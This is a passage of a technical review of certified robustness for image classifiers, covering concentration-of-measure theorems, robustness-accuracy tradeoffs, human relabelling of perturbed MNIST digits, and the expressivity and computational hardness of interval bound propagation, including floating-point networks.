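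They also concede that finding separation in a sample doesn't prove that all the images a classifier might receive are separated. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up between the test and training sets. The first part of the premise is therefore a measured fact for a fixed, separated set of images, but an inference for new ones.

### Theorems that make adversarial examples unavoidable

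Several theorems from 2018 seem to contradict that inference. According to them, every classifier, however it is trained, has adversarial examples close to most inputs. They all use concentration of measure, the fact that in high dimensions nearly every point is close to any set that fills a fair share of the space. If the inputs a classifier gets wrong form such a set, nearly every input it gets right is close to one it gets wrong. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) explains how this limits the robustness of any model. A model with a given error probability can be at most as robust as one whose errors form the set of that probability with the fewest inputs nearby.

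The theorems need assumptions about the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ and assume that each class has a bounded probability density. Let U be its largest value. U is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube and grows as the class becomes more concentrated. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and measure changes by Euclidean distance. A random image of this class is then misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with a probability of at least

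1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97 per cent. A distance of 1 is short in this space, since opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are about 55 apart.

The result is much weaker for the l-infinity norm. The formula stays the same, but ε must now be well below 1. At ε = 8/255 and U = 1, it gives 1 − 5.0, which is negative and so rules out nothing. Shafahi and colleagues point out this weakness and give a tighter version that takes into account how much of the cube the class occupies. Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so that U = 10. For at least one class, the tighter version guarantees that about 13 per cent of the images are misclassified or open to attack at 8/255, which would still allow a robust accuracy of 87 per cent.

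Real images are also far more concentrated than that. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and images may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the cube. In that case, U is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to every image would thicken the surface, but a thin layer still has a very large U.

They also show that the number of pixels isn't the cause. If each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the Euclidean distance needed to fool every classifier grows by the factor b, as does the size of the image. CIFAR-10 images and MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136), but CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U. They call the question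 in their title ill-posed, because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) assume that the data are spread evenly over two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and that the classifier makes some mistakes. If the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500 and an accuracy of 99 per cent, this bound is 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. They trained a ReLU network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack still found mistakes at an average distance of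 0.18 on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

This theorem allows an ideal classifier. A rule that compares the length of the input with 1.15 makes no mistakes on the spheres, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with squared activations to perfect accuracy on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest number of examples. For real images too, a very small error rate doesn't imply robustness, because the few misclassified inputs can be close to almost all the others.

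The assumption in Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, is that a smooth function g generates the images from d independent normally distributed numbers. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which it stretches a distance. If no class has more than half of the images, the share of images that change class within a distance η is at least

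1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L this is 83 per cent. After normalisation, the images have a typical size of about √d, so 2L is a small change if d is large and L is not.

The bound covers every classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore argue that either small changes fool people too, or no smooth generator with many dimensions describes natural images. A smooth generator leaves no gap between the classes. If we gradually change its input from one that produces a cat to one that produces a dog, the image also changes gradually, so somewhere along the way two nearly identical images have different labels. Yang and colleagues found no such pairs, but their sample of a few tens of thousands of images could easily have missed them.

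Attempts to measure concentration in real data favour the premise. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated it from samples of image datasets and concluded that concentration isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gave examples on a sphere in 100 dimensions where a fairly robust classifier exists once both classes are confined to small regions. The discussion hasn't moved far since. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still states the result of Shafahi and colleagues under the condition that the density stays bounded as the dimension grows, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the geometry alone is unlikely to explain adversarial examples in practice.

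### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Even if no geometric theorem rules out an ideal classifier, accuracy and robustness might still conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes to an image could fool the more accurate ones. It fitted a curve to the most robust network at each level of accuracy. Along that curve, the change needed to fool the network shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. This finding covers only networks that had been trained by then, so it doesn't rule out one that is both more accurate and more robust.

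Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict may be inherent, based on an example that Yang and colleagues describe. In this example, each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) except for an occasional sign flip, and many weak features, which are normally distributed around r or −r depending on the label.

Suppose the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, and there are 10,000 weak ones with r = 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87 per cent of the time. But an attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average from around 0.03 to around −0.03, and a classifier that relies on its sign is then wrong 99.87 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without this attack,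 but it loses the extra accuracy that the weak features provide when there is no attack.

Yang and colleagues reply that the proof only works for ε of at least 2r. A shift of that size moves the weak features from the typical values of one class to those of the other. The classes also overlap, because a normal distribution extends over all values, so they aren't separated as the image datasets are. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but its assumptions don't match the measurements.

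Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in training instead. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, an ordinary network classified 93.81 per cent of the test images correctly, but none under a ten-step attack. A network trained with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output within the ball, classified 84.46 per cent correctly without the attack and 48.58 per cent under it. The same network withstood the attack on about 91 per cent of the training images, so much of this robustness did not carry over to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the two test figures to 84.69 and 52.32 per cent, so the original network hadn't reached an inherent limit, if there is one.

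### A ceiling from uncertain labels

The distance classifier assumes that every image has one correct label, but some images don't. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier when labels are uncertain in this way. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness increases this error, because the classifier must give an image and its neighbours the same label even though their correct labels may differ. They estimate that no classifier can exceed a certified accuracy of 67.49 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The best result they knew of, from 2023, was 62.84 per cent.

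The estimate takes four steps.

1. Estimate the probability density of each class by placing a smooth bump on each of its images and adding up the bumps.
2. Spread each density evenly over the epsilon-ball, which mathematicians call convolution.
3. Assign every point to the class with the highest resulting density, and mark all points within ε of a place where this class changes.
4. Add the probability of the marked points to the probability, elsewhere, that the label differs from the assigned class. The ceiling is 1 minus this sum.

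Moons is an artificial dataset with two numbers per input and a known density. At ε = 0.15, the method gives a ceiling of 85.72 per cent on this dataset, and a network with certified training reached 84.24 per cent.

There is good reason to doubt the figure for CIFAR-10. The dataset has only 5,000 training images per class, very few for a space with so many dimensions, so the overlap between the estimated densities depends heavily on the shape and width of the bumps. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, at between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent, so most of the 32.51 per cent that they call unattainable on CIFAR-10 must come from the spreading and the marking. The TRADES network withstood a (fairly weak) attack on about 91 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images at four times this ε, so whatever limits robustness doesn't apply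 to those images themselves.

The formula also doesn't give a strict ceiling. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from two equally frequent classes, one spread evenly over [0, 1] and the other over [1.1, 2.1], and ε = 0.1. A threshold at 1.05 is correct and robust on 95 per cent of the inputs, but the four steps give a ceiling of only 94.4 per cent, because the last step weights the points by the spread-out densities instead of the original ones.

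Zhang and Sun answer the separation argument by pointing out that cameras and compression always lose information. They cite a study in which people re-annotated CIFAR-10 images and left more than a third of them without a fixed label. This is a fair objection to an ideal classifier for all photographs and supports a ceiling somewhat below 100 per cent, but the evidence for 67.49 per cent is weak. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the analysis to classifiers that need to be right only on most of each ball, and finds that their limit is the same as the limit for full robustness on a much smaller ball.

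### When the correct label changes inside the ball

Separation of the balls doesn't guarantee the second part of the premise. Even if the images in a dataset are far apart, images that nobody collected may lie between them and show something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images for MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the digit of another class that came closest to it after small shifts and rotations, then used that digit to alter the original by at most ε per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label.

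| Images | Success at ε = 0.3 | Success at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by the program | 21% | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 26% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed label. The attacks succeeded at 0.4 because an attacker can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, making an erased stroke and a new one look almost equally bright.

For these images, a certificate guarantees a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with 87 per cent certified accuracy at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label to 96 per cent of the 100 images from the program, as the proof requires for most of them, but agreed with the people on only 63 per cent. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the people on 12 per cent. The proof is correct, but the assumption that every image in the ball deserves the same label is false.

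An ordinary network agreed with people's new labels for altered digits more often than any of the robust networks did. At ε = 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33 per cent of the relabelled digits, while a network trained to withstand attacks of that size agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this excessive robustness doesn't lower test accuracy on MNIST because the digits are centred and cleaned, and the test set has no ambiguous digits that fall between classes.

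MNIST passes the separation test at ε = 0.3, since the balls stay apart up to 0.368, yet people relabelled at least a fifth of the digits at this ε. The distance between collected images can therefore overstate the largest ε for which the labels are correct. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

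In earlier demonstrations on natural images, a change of 16/255 could make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, although the separation between classes would have allowed robustness to any change below 27/255. A change of 32/255 was enough to blend one class into another.

### Datasets and values of epsilon for which the premise is credible

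For MNIST, the premise is credible at ε = 0.1, where the digits are more than seven times ε apart and a white stroke keeps at least 90 per cent of its brightness. At ε = 0.3 it fails for a fifth to a quarter of the digits, and at ε = 0.4 it fails for most of them. A high certified accuracy at ε = 0.4 is therefore partly a defect.

The premise that an ideal robust classifier exists is credible for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and at 8/255 for images whose label people agree on. The separation between classes is more than three times what 8/255 requires, and the demonstrations that changed human labels used at least three times this ε. That evidence about people is indirect, and stronger for 2/255. SVHN meets the separation requirement at 8/255 by a smaller margin, as its closest images with different labels are 24/255 apart and need to be more than 16/255 apart. Restricted ImageNet easily meets the requirement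 at 0.005. The full ImageNet has many more classes, some very similar, so its separation can't be inferred from the restricted version, and at 16/255 the premise fails for at least some images.

The existence theorems hold despite the exceptions, because Theorem 7.4 applies to any set of images that has a correct and robust labelling. Ambiguous photographs and mislabelled duplicates lower the best possible certified accuracy by about their share of the test set. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that share appears far too small to explain why certified accuracy is only 32.04 per cent.

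## Can such a network be built at a feasible size and run on a real computer?

The recipe of Baader and colleagues lists grid boxes for every slice and builds a bump for each box on the list, and the number of possible grid boxes is enormous. If the grid divides the range of each pixel into M cells, it has M + 1 grid points per pixel, and we specify a grid box by choosing a lower and a higher grid point for every pixel. For m pixels this gives

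(M(M + 1)/2)ᵐ

boxes. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With only ten cells there are 55 choices for each pixel, and 55 to the power 784 is about 10¹³⁶⁴. With 255 cells, one for each step between stored pixel values, there are more than 10³⁵³⁸ boxes.

Wang and colleagues count 10m − 3 ReLUs for a single bump in the original recipe, or 7,837 for an MNIST image. Baader and colleagues give a lower figure, 6m − 1, but it counts only two ReLUs for each minimum, and their formula for the minimum uses four. Wang and colleagues' own version uses two steps per pixel, one for each side of the box, and a final step that combines them. Each step takes two ReLUs, so a bump needs 4m + 2, or 3,138 for an MNIST image. This saves more than half the ReLUs in each bump, but the saving makes no practical difference when there may be 10¹³⁶⁴ bumps.

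Not every grid box gets onto a list, and a bump is redundant if its box lies inside another box on the same list. Dropping the redundant bumps can still leave far too many. For example, if f is the average brightness of a 784-pixel image, with ten cells per pixel and slices of height 0.1, then by my count a slice near the middle still needs more than 10⁷⁷⁰ bumps.

But a single neuron with 784 weights of 1/784 computes the same average, and IBP is exact for it because each pixel enters the calculation only once. So we can't infer from the recipe's size how large a provable network has to be.

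### A network that memorises its training images

A finite set of images needs far fewer bumps, because we can place one on each image instead of using a grid. Each bump equals 1 on the epsilon-ball around its image and falls to 0 within a further distance s. The score of a class is the sum of the bumps on its images.

If all differently labelled images are at least 2ε + s apart, IBP certifies that the network classifies the whole ball around an image correctly. The image's own bump has the interval [1, 1], and the other bumps of its class can't be negative, so the score of the correct class is at least 1. The ball lies outside every bump of every other class, so IBP returns [0, 0] for those scores.

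Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the closest differently labelled training images in MNIST as 0.737. At ε = 0.3, this leaves 0.137 for s. With 60,000 training images and 3,138 ReLUs per bump, the network has about 188 million ReLUs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same calculation gives about 615 million. These totals are calculated from the size of a bump and describe networks written down by hand, without training.

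Bumps can also share steps. An MNIST pixel has only 256 possible values, so the bumps need at most 512 different steps for each pixel. With sharing, the network has fewer than a million ReLUs, though it still needs about 94 million connections between the steps and the images. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these connections take up less than 0.4 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can handle.

This network has a certified accuracy of 100 per cent on the training set, but it is a lookup table. A new image gets a positive score only if it is close to a stored image in every pixel. Two images nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, so nearly all new images score 0 for every class. The network then gives a default answer, which is right about one time in ten.

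Wider bumps don't solve this. Suppose that 100 pixels near the edge of an image can each be black or white without changing which digit it shows. The image then has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, versions that show the same digit. A bump that covers less than the full range of each pixel can equal 1 on only one of these versions, so a lookup table would need that many bumps for this digit alone. A network that gave those 100 pixels a weight of zero would need no extra bumps, but someone would first have to work out from the training images which pixels don't matter.

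There is therefore a small, provably robust network for any finite set of well-separated images. But proving that a network is robust on its training images is no evidence that it will classify new images correctly.

### Approximating the range of a network

Ordinary training already produces networks that classify new images well. Baader and colleagues prove that a suitable provable version of such a network exists. However, Wang and colleagues show that no efficient method can find it in every case, unless there are efficient methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

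They study a simpler task called range approximation. Let f be a network whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, and let l and u be its smallest and largest outputs. The task is to find two numbers a ≤ b between 0 and 1 such that

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

This is the condition for interval approximation, applied only to the box that contains all possible inputs. The task allows any method of finding a and b. An efficient converter would solve it, since one run of IBP on the converted network would return a and b.

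If δ is 1/2 or more, the answer a = b = 1/2 is always acceptable, because no number between 0 and 1 is more than 1/2 away from it. For every δ below 1/2, the task is NP-hard and coNP-hard. This means that a fast method for the task would give a fast method for every problem in NP, where a "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, and every problem in coNP, where a "no" answer has such evidence.

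Unlike many hard optimisation problems, range approximation stays hard when a rough answer is enough. Even finding the maximum to within 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard.

### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

The NP-hardness proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses with three terms each, such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃". The question is whether we can set the variables to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term.

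Wang and colleagues turn a formula with k clauses into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not X" becomes 1 − x. The rest of the network consists of three kinds of steps, which any squashable activation function can perform when suitably scaled and shifted.

| Step | Its input | Output for low inputs | Output for high inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁, one for each term | value of the term | −0.2 to −0.1 (input up to 0.6) | 0.5 to 0.6 (input from 0.7) |
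| t₂, one for each clause | sum of the clause's three t₁ outputs | −1 or less (input up to 0) | 1/(2k) to 1/k (input from 0.1) |
| t₃, one for the formula | sum of all the t₂ outputs | below 1/2 − δ (input up to 0) | above 1/2 + δ (input from 0.5) |

If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, we can feed that setting to the network. Every clause has a true term, so its t₁ outputs add up to at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. Each clause then contributes at least 1/(2k), so the k clauses together contribute at least 1/2, and the network's output is above 1/2 + δ.

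Showing that the output stays low when no setting works is harder, because the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Suppose some input gives an output above 1/2 − δ. Then the sum of the clause outputs is positive. No clause can have an output of −1 or less, since each of the others adds at most 1/k. So in every clause the t₁ outputs have a positive sum, which requires a term with a value above 0.6. If we set each variable to true when its input is at least 0.6 and to false otherwise, that term becomes true in every clause, so the formula is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 therefore can't produce a high output unless some setting works. For example, if every input is 0.5, all the t₁ outputs are negative and the network's output is low.

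The largest output is thus above 1/2 + δ if the formula can be true, and at most 1/2 − δ if it can't. In a range approximation with tolerance δ, b is above 1/2 in the first case and at most 1/2 in the second, so comparing b with 1/2 solves the puzzle.

To prove coNP-hardness, Wang and colleagues use a similar network to test whether a formula is true for every setting of its variables. The NP-hardness proof also implies Katz and colleagues' result that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-hard, and extends it to all squashable activation functions.

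### What "Δ₂-intermediate" means

Wang and colleagues also put an upper limit on the difficulty. They describe the task for δ below 1/2 as "Δ₂-intermediate", which means it is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP but still within Δ₂. They define Δ₂ as the problems in both Σ₂ and Π₂, though textbooks usually reserve the name for a class that may be smaller. A problem is in Σ₂ if we can write it as "there is a u such that, for every v, a quick check succeeds", and in Π₂ if we can write it as "for every u there is a v such that a quick check succeeds".

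The range of a network fits this definition. The claim that the range is [a, b] means that some inputs x and y satisfy f(x) = a and f(y) = b, and that every input z satisfies a ≤ f(z) ≤ b. The condition on z doesn't depend on x and y, so we can state the two parts in either order, and the claim is in both classes. This upper bound assumes that the network runs in polynomial time and that its inputs have finite precision, but the hardness result needs neither assumption.

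Wang and colleagues describe the task as strictly harder than NP-complete problems, on the common assumption that coNP is not contained in NP. The difference is small in practice, because with a fast way to answer questions such as "does any input give an output above 1/2?", we could halve the possible range of the maximum with each answer. Six answers would locate the maximum to within 0.01, and six more would do the same for the minimum. Complete verifiers answer questions of this type, so the difficulty is in answering each one.

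### What the hardness result rules out

The result rules out an efficient program that converts any network into one whose IBP bounds are close to the original network's true range. Using only small epsilon-balls doesn't avoid the problem in the worst case, because a network's first layer can magnify a small ball until it fills the whole range of inputs. The 3SAT construction therefore works for a ball of any size.

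Wang and colleagues also conclude that having a robust network doesn't make it easy to build a provably robust one. This is true if the new network has to match the old one's range on every box, but not if it only has to be provably robust on a given list of images. If the old network is robust at every image on the list, the balls around images that it classifies differently don't overlap. We can therefore run it once on each image to get its answer and place a bump there, as in the lookup table. The new network agrees with the old one on the whole list, IBP certifies every image, and the number of bumps equals the number of images. This meets both requirements of Theorem 7.4. However, the new network may disagree with the old one on other images, and the old network's answers on those images are the reason for wanting to convert it.

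The hardness result concerns the time needed to find a provable network, so it also doesn't show that such networks have to be large. A compact one might exist in every case but take exponentially long to find.

The result also doesn't apply to any particular set of photographs. The hard cases are networks that encode logic puzzles, and a network trained on images may be much easier to analyse. Certified training also avoids the conversion problem, because it doesn't have to reproduce a given network. Any weights that classify the images well and give tight bounds will do, but experiments are needed to show whether training can find them.

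### Networks that compute with rounded numbers

The theorems so far assume that networks calculate with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited range and number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The computer rounds the result of every addition or multiplication to the nearest number it can store.

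The existing proofs fail when numbers are rounded. The formula that Baader and colleagues use for the minimum of x and y adds and subtracts them. If x is 1 and y is one billionth, both x + y and x − y round to 1 in the 32-bit format, and the formula returns 0 instead of one billionth. The steep steps that Wang and colleagues use can require factors too large for the format.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues solved these problems in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, which they presented in 2025 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Let f be any function of d real inputs, continuous or not, and let f̂ be the same function with its values rounded to floating-point numbers. Their theorem is that there is a floating-point network ν such that, for every box B of floating-point inputs between −1 and 1,

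ν#(B) = [smallest value of f̂ on B, largest value of f̂ on B].

The IBP bounds are exact, with no tolerance δ. IBP here uses the same rounding as the network, so its bounds apply to the values the computer calculates. The order of the additions is part of the network's definition because rounded sums can depend on it.

The theorem holds for the usual floating-point formats and for every activation function that meets a mild condition. Roughly, the function must be able to output exactly zero, have a threshold that separates lower outputs from higher ones, and not be too steep. Hwang and colleagues show that ReLU, the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and five other common functions qualify if the computer rounds their values correctly.

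### Why rounding makes exact bounds possible

A ReLU network is continuous, so a bump it computes can't jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box. It has to slope, and with real numbers, some inputs fall on the slope. IBP loses precision on input boxes that overlap the slope. Floating-point numbers have gaps between them, and the slope can fit inside one of these gaps. The bump is then 0 or 1 at every floating-point input.

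Rounding also makes it possible to build such jumps. In the 32-bit format, the numbers just above 2²³ = 8,388,608 are 1 apart. Adding 2²³ to a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and then subtracting it would return x in exact arithmetic. On a computer, the addition rounds to a whole number, so the result is 0 if x is at most 0.5 and 1 if it is above 0.5. IBP is exact too. For x in [0.6, 0.9], both ends become 8,388,609 after the addition, and the final interval is [1, 1].

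This example has no activation function, which is the same as using the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, however many layers it has. Hwang and colleagues' theorem still covers the identity because rounding produces the steps. They also prove that a program that uses only floating-point additions, multiplications and constants can reproduce the results of any floating-point program that takes finite inputs and always halts with a finite or infinite number.

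Their construction has four stages.

1. Build exact switches that test whether one input is at least a given number, or at most a given number.
2. Combine two switches per input into a test for whether the inputs lie in a given box.
3. For any set S of inputs, add up the tests for all the boxes inside S and apply another switch. This tests whether the inputs lie in S.
4. For each floating-point number z, let S be the set of inputs where f̂ is at least z. Add up the tests for these sets, weighting each by the gap between z and the next lower number.

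The last stage resembles the slicing of Baader and colleagues, with slices as thin as the gaps between stored numbers. For a function f̂ with no negative values and a box B, the test for z is certainly on if z is at most the smallest value of f̂ on B, because the whole box then lies in the set for z. The test is certainly off if z is above the largest value. Only the tests in between are uncertain, so adding up all the tests gives exactly the smallest and largest values of f̂ on B. Rounding the running total removes the effect of small errors in the weights.

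A robust classifier for floating-point images therefore has a provably robust counterpart that gives the same answers. The real-number version of this result required a positive margin, and ties between classes were a further problem. Neither matters here, because f no longer has to be continuous. For each class, we can use the function that equals 1 where the classifier picks that class and 0 elsewhere. On a ball where the classifier always picks the same class, IBP returns [1, 1] for that class's score and [0, 0] for all the others.

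### The size of the floating-point network

The theorem sets no limit on the number of neurons, though Hwang and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of inputs, the network's depth doesn't depend on the target function. The network can be extremely wide, because its third stage adds up a test for every box inside a set. The 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, which form about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ intervals. For 784 pixels, a set that contains all possible inputs has about 10¹⁴³⁹¹ boxes, far more than the grid of ten cells. As with the grid, this count applies to one construction and is not a lower limit for every network.

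Rounding also keeps the sum of so many terms from exceeding the largest number in the format. If a computer keeps adding 1 in the 32-bit format, the total stops at 16,777,216, because the next sum rounds back down. Hwang and colleagues choose the terms so that the total stops growing in the same way after it passes the switch's threshold.

A published Python program carries out the construction, but no computer could write out the general network even for images as small as MNIST's. The lookup table for MNIST does run in 32-bit arithmetic. Its sums are whole numbers no larger than 784, which the format stores exactly. If we make each bump slightly wider than its ball, rounding errors at the edges can't affect the certificates.

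Hwang and colleagues suggest that theorems designed for relaxations tighter than IBP may lead to more compact constructions.

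## What can interval proofs not establish?

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that IBP cannot fully certify any ReLU network on a certain dataset of three points. This is consistent with the existence theorem the same three researchers had proved two years earlier, because the newer result concerns whether a single network can have certificates at every radius up to the point where the balls touch. A second theorem in the paper fixes the radius in advance, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

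### Alternating points and one hidden layer

Both theorems use two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and the classifier predicts the sign of a single output. For the one-layer result, each input is a single number. The points, which Mirman and colleagues call flips, are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and +1, starting with −1. The network has to output exactly −1 or +1 at each flip, and the IBP bounds on the ball of radius α around it have to lie entirely on the correct side of zero. Neighbouring balls do not touch as long as α is below 1.

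Their Theorem 4.6 states that no ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more flips. At α = 0.5, that minimum is 9 points, from 2 to 18.

A simplified version of their argument shows where the limit comes from. Between two neighbouring flips, the output changes by 2 over a distance of 2, so its slope must be at least 1 somewhere in one gap, at most −1 somewhere in the next, and so on. The slope can change only at a kink, an input where some ReLU switches on or off. If a neuron multiplies its input by N and the network multiplies the neuron's output by M, the slope changes by |MN| at that neuron's kink.

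There are six gaps between 4 and 16, so the slope reverses five times, by at least 2 each time. The values of |MN| for the neurons with kinks in this stretch therefore add up to at least 10. Each of these neurons is active everywhere on one side of its kink, so it is active at either 2 or 18. At one of these two points, the values of |MN| for the active neurons must therefore add up to at least 5.

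IBP gives each active neuron's contribution a range that extends α|MN| above and below its value at the centre of the ball. It treats the neurons as unrelated, so these errors add up to at least 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The correct output at either end point is −1, so the IBP interval contains everything from −3.5 to 1.5 and doesn't prove the sign. (The same count already rules out six points at this radius, so nine is not the exact limit.)

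This argument depends on the outputs being exactly −1 and +1, although a classifier only has to get the sign right. Without that condition, the limit disappears. Consider the network

f(x) = −1 + 10·ReLU(x − 3) − 100·ReLU(x − 5) + 1000·ReLU(x − 7) − …,

in which each new neuron has ten times the weight of the one before it. Applying the IBP rules at α = 0.5 gives these bounds:

| Point | Label | Output | IBP bounds on the ball |
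|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | [−1, −1] |
| 4 | +1 | 9 | [4, 14] |
| 6 | −1 | −71 | [−126, −16] |
| 8 | +1 | 749 | [194, 1304] |

Every interval is on the correct side of zero, and the pattern continues for any number of points. With a larger growth factor, the same holds for any α below 1. The network is impractical because its outputs become enormous (about −74 million at the ninth point), but it is a provably robust classifier with one hidden layer. Theorem 4.6 excludes it only because its outputs have the wrong size.

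A second hidden layer removes the limit even if the outputs must be exactly −1 and +1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use two nested ReLUs to build a ramp:

S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − p)/(q − p)).

The ramp is 0 up to p, rises to 1 at q and stays there. IBP computes its range exactly on every interval. We can place one ramp in each gap between neighbouring balls, start from −1, and alternately add and subtract twice each ramp. Every ramp is constant on every ball, so IBP returns exactly [−1, −1] or [1, 1]. The one-layer theorem is therefore a reason to use more than one hidden layer, which image classifiers already do.

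### Three points that no network can fully certify

Mirman and colleagues use a dataset of three points, −2, 0 and 2, with the labels −1, +1 and −1. The closest points are 2 apart, so their balls of radius ε do not overlap for any ε below 1. They call a network completely provable on this dataset if, for every ε below 1 and each of the three points, the IBP bounds on the ball lie on the correct side of zero. Their general result, Corollary 5.12, states that no ReLU network of any depth or shape is completely provable on this dataset.

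A robust classifier for these points is easy to write down:

f(x) = 1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

It equals −1 at −2, rises to 1 at 0 and falls to −1 at 2. Its sign is correct on all three balls for every ε below 1, and a complete verifier could confirm this for any such ε. But on the ball [−ε, ε], IBP computes

1 − [0, ε] − [0, ε] = [1 − 2ε, 1],

while the true range is [1 − ε, 1]. The lower bound reaches zero at ε = 1/2, so IBP certifies the middle point only for smaller radii.

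Another network might do better, but no network can reach every radius below 1. The proof assumes that a completely provable network f exists and derives a contradiction.

1. The output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right of it. Since f is continuous, f(−1) = 0. For the same reason, f(1) = 0.
2. Theorem 5.10 of Mirman and colleagues covers networks that send different inputs to the same value. Take the smallest box containing these inputs. The theorem states that there is a second box, strictly inside the first, on which the IBP bounds already include that value.
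3. Applied to the inputs −1 and 1, this gives an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose IBP bounds include 0.
4. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, which is below 1. The ball [−ε, ε] contains [a, b], and enlarging the input box never tightens IBP bounds. The bounds on this ball therefore include 0, so IBP can't certify the middle point at this ε.

To prove Theorem 5.10, the main step in their argument, Mirman and colleagues break the network down into elementary operations: copying a number, multiplying it by a nonzero constant, adding two numbers, applying a ReLU and producing a constant. The network gives the same output for the inputs −1 and 1, so some operation must turn different numbers into the same number. Copying and multiplying keep different numbers different, so the important cases are addition and the ReLU.

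The network for 1 − |x| adds two neurons, which have the values (0, 1) at the input −1 and (1, 0) at the input 1. Both pairs add up to 1, so the two inputs get the same output. The midpoint of the two pairs, (1/2, 1/2), also adds up to 1, but the network never produces it because one of the two neurons is always zero. IBP can't exclude this midpoint, since it bounds the neurons separately. On the input interval [−1/2, 1/2], it gives both neurons the range [0, 1/2], which allows (1/2, 1/2) and therefore an output of 0.

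The same happens whenever addition gives two pairs the same sum, since the pair halfway between them also has that sum. A ReLU maps two different numbers to the same value only if neither is positive, and then it also maps their midpoint to zero. In both cases the midpoint is well inside the range of the two values, so IBP still includes it when the range is slightly smaller. Mirman and colleagues then work backwards through the earlier operations to show that a slightly smaller input box is enough to produce such a range.

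### Why this does not contradict the existence theorem

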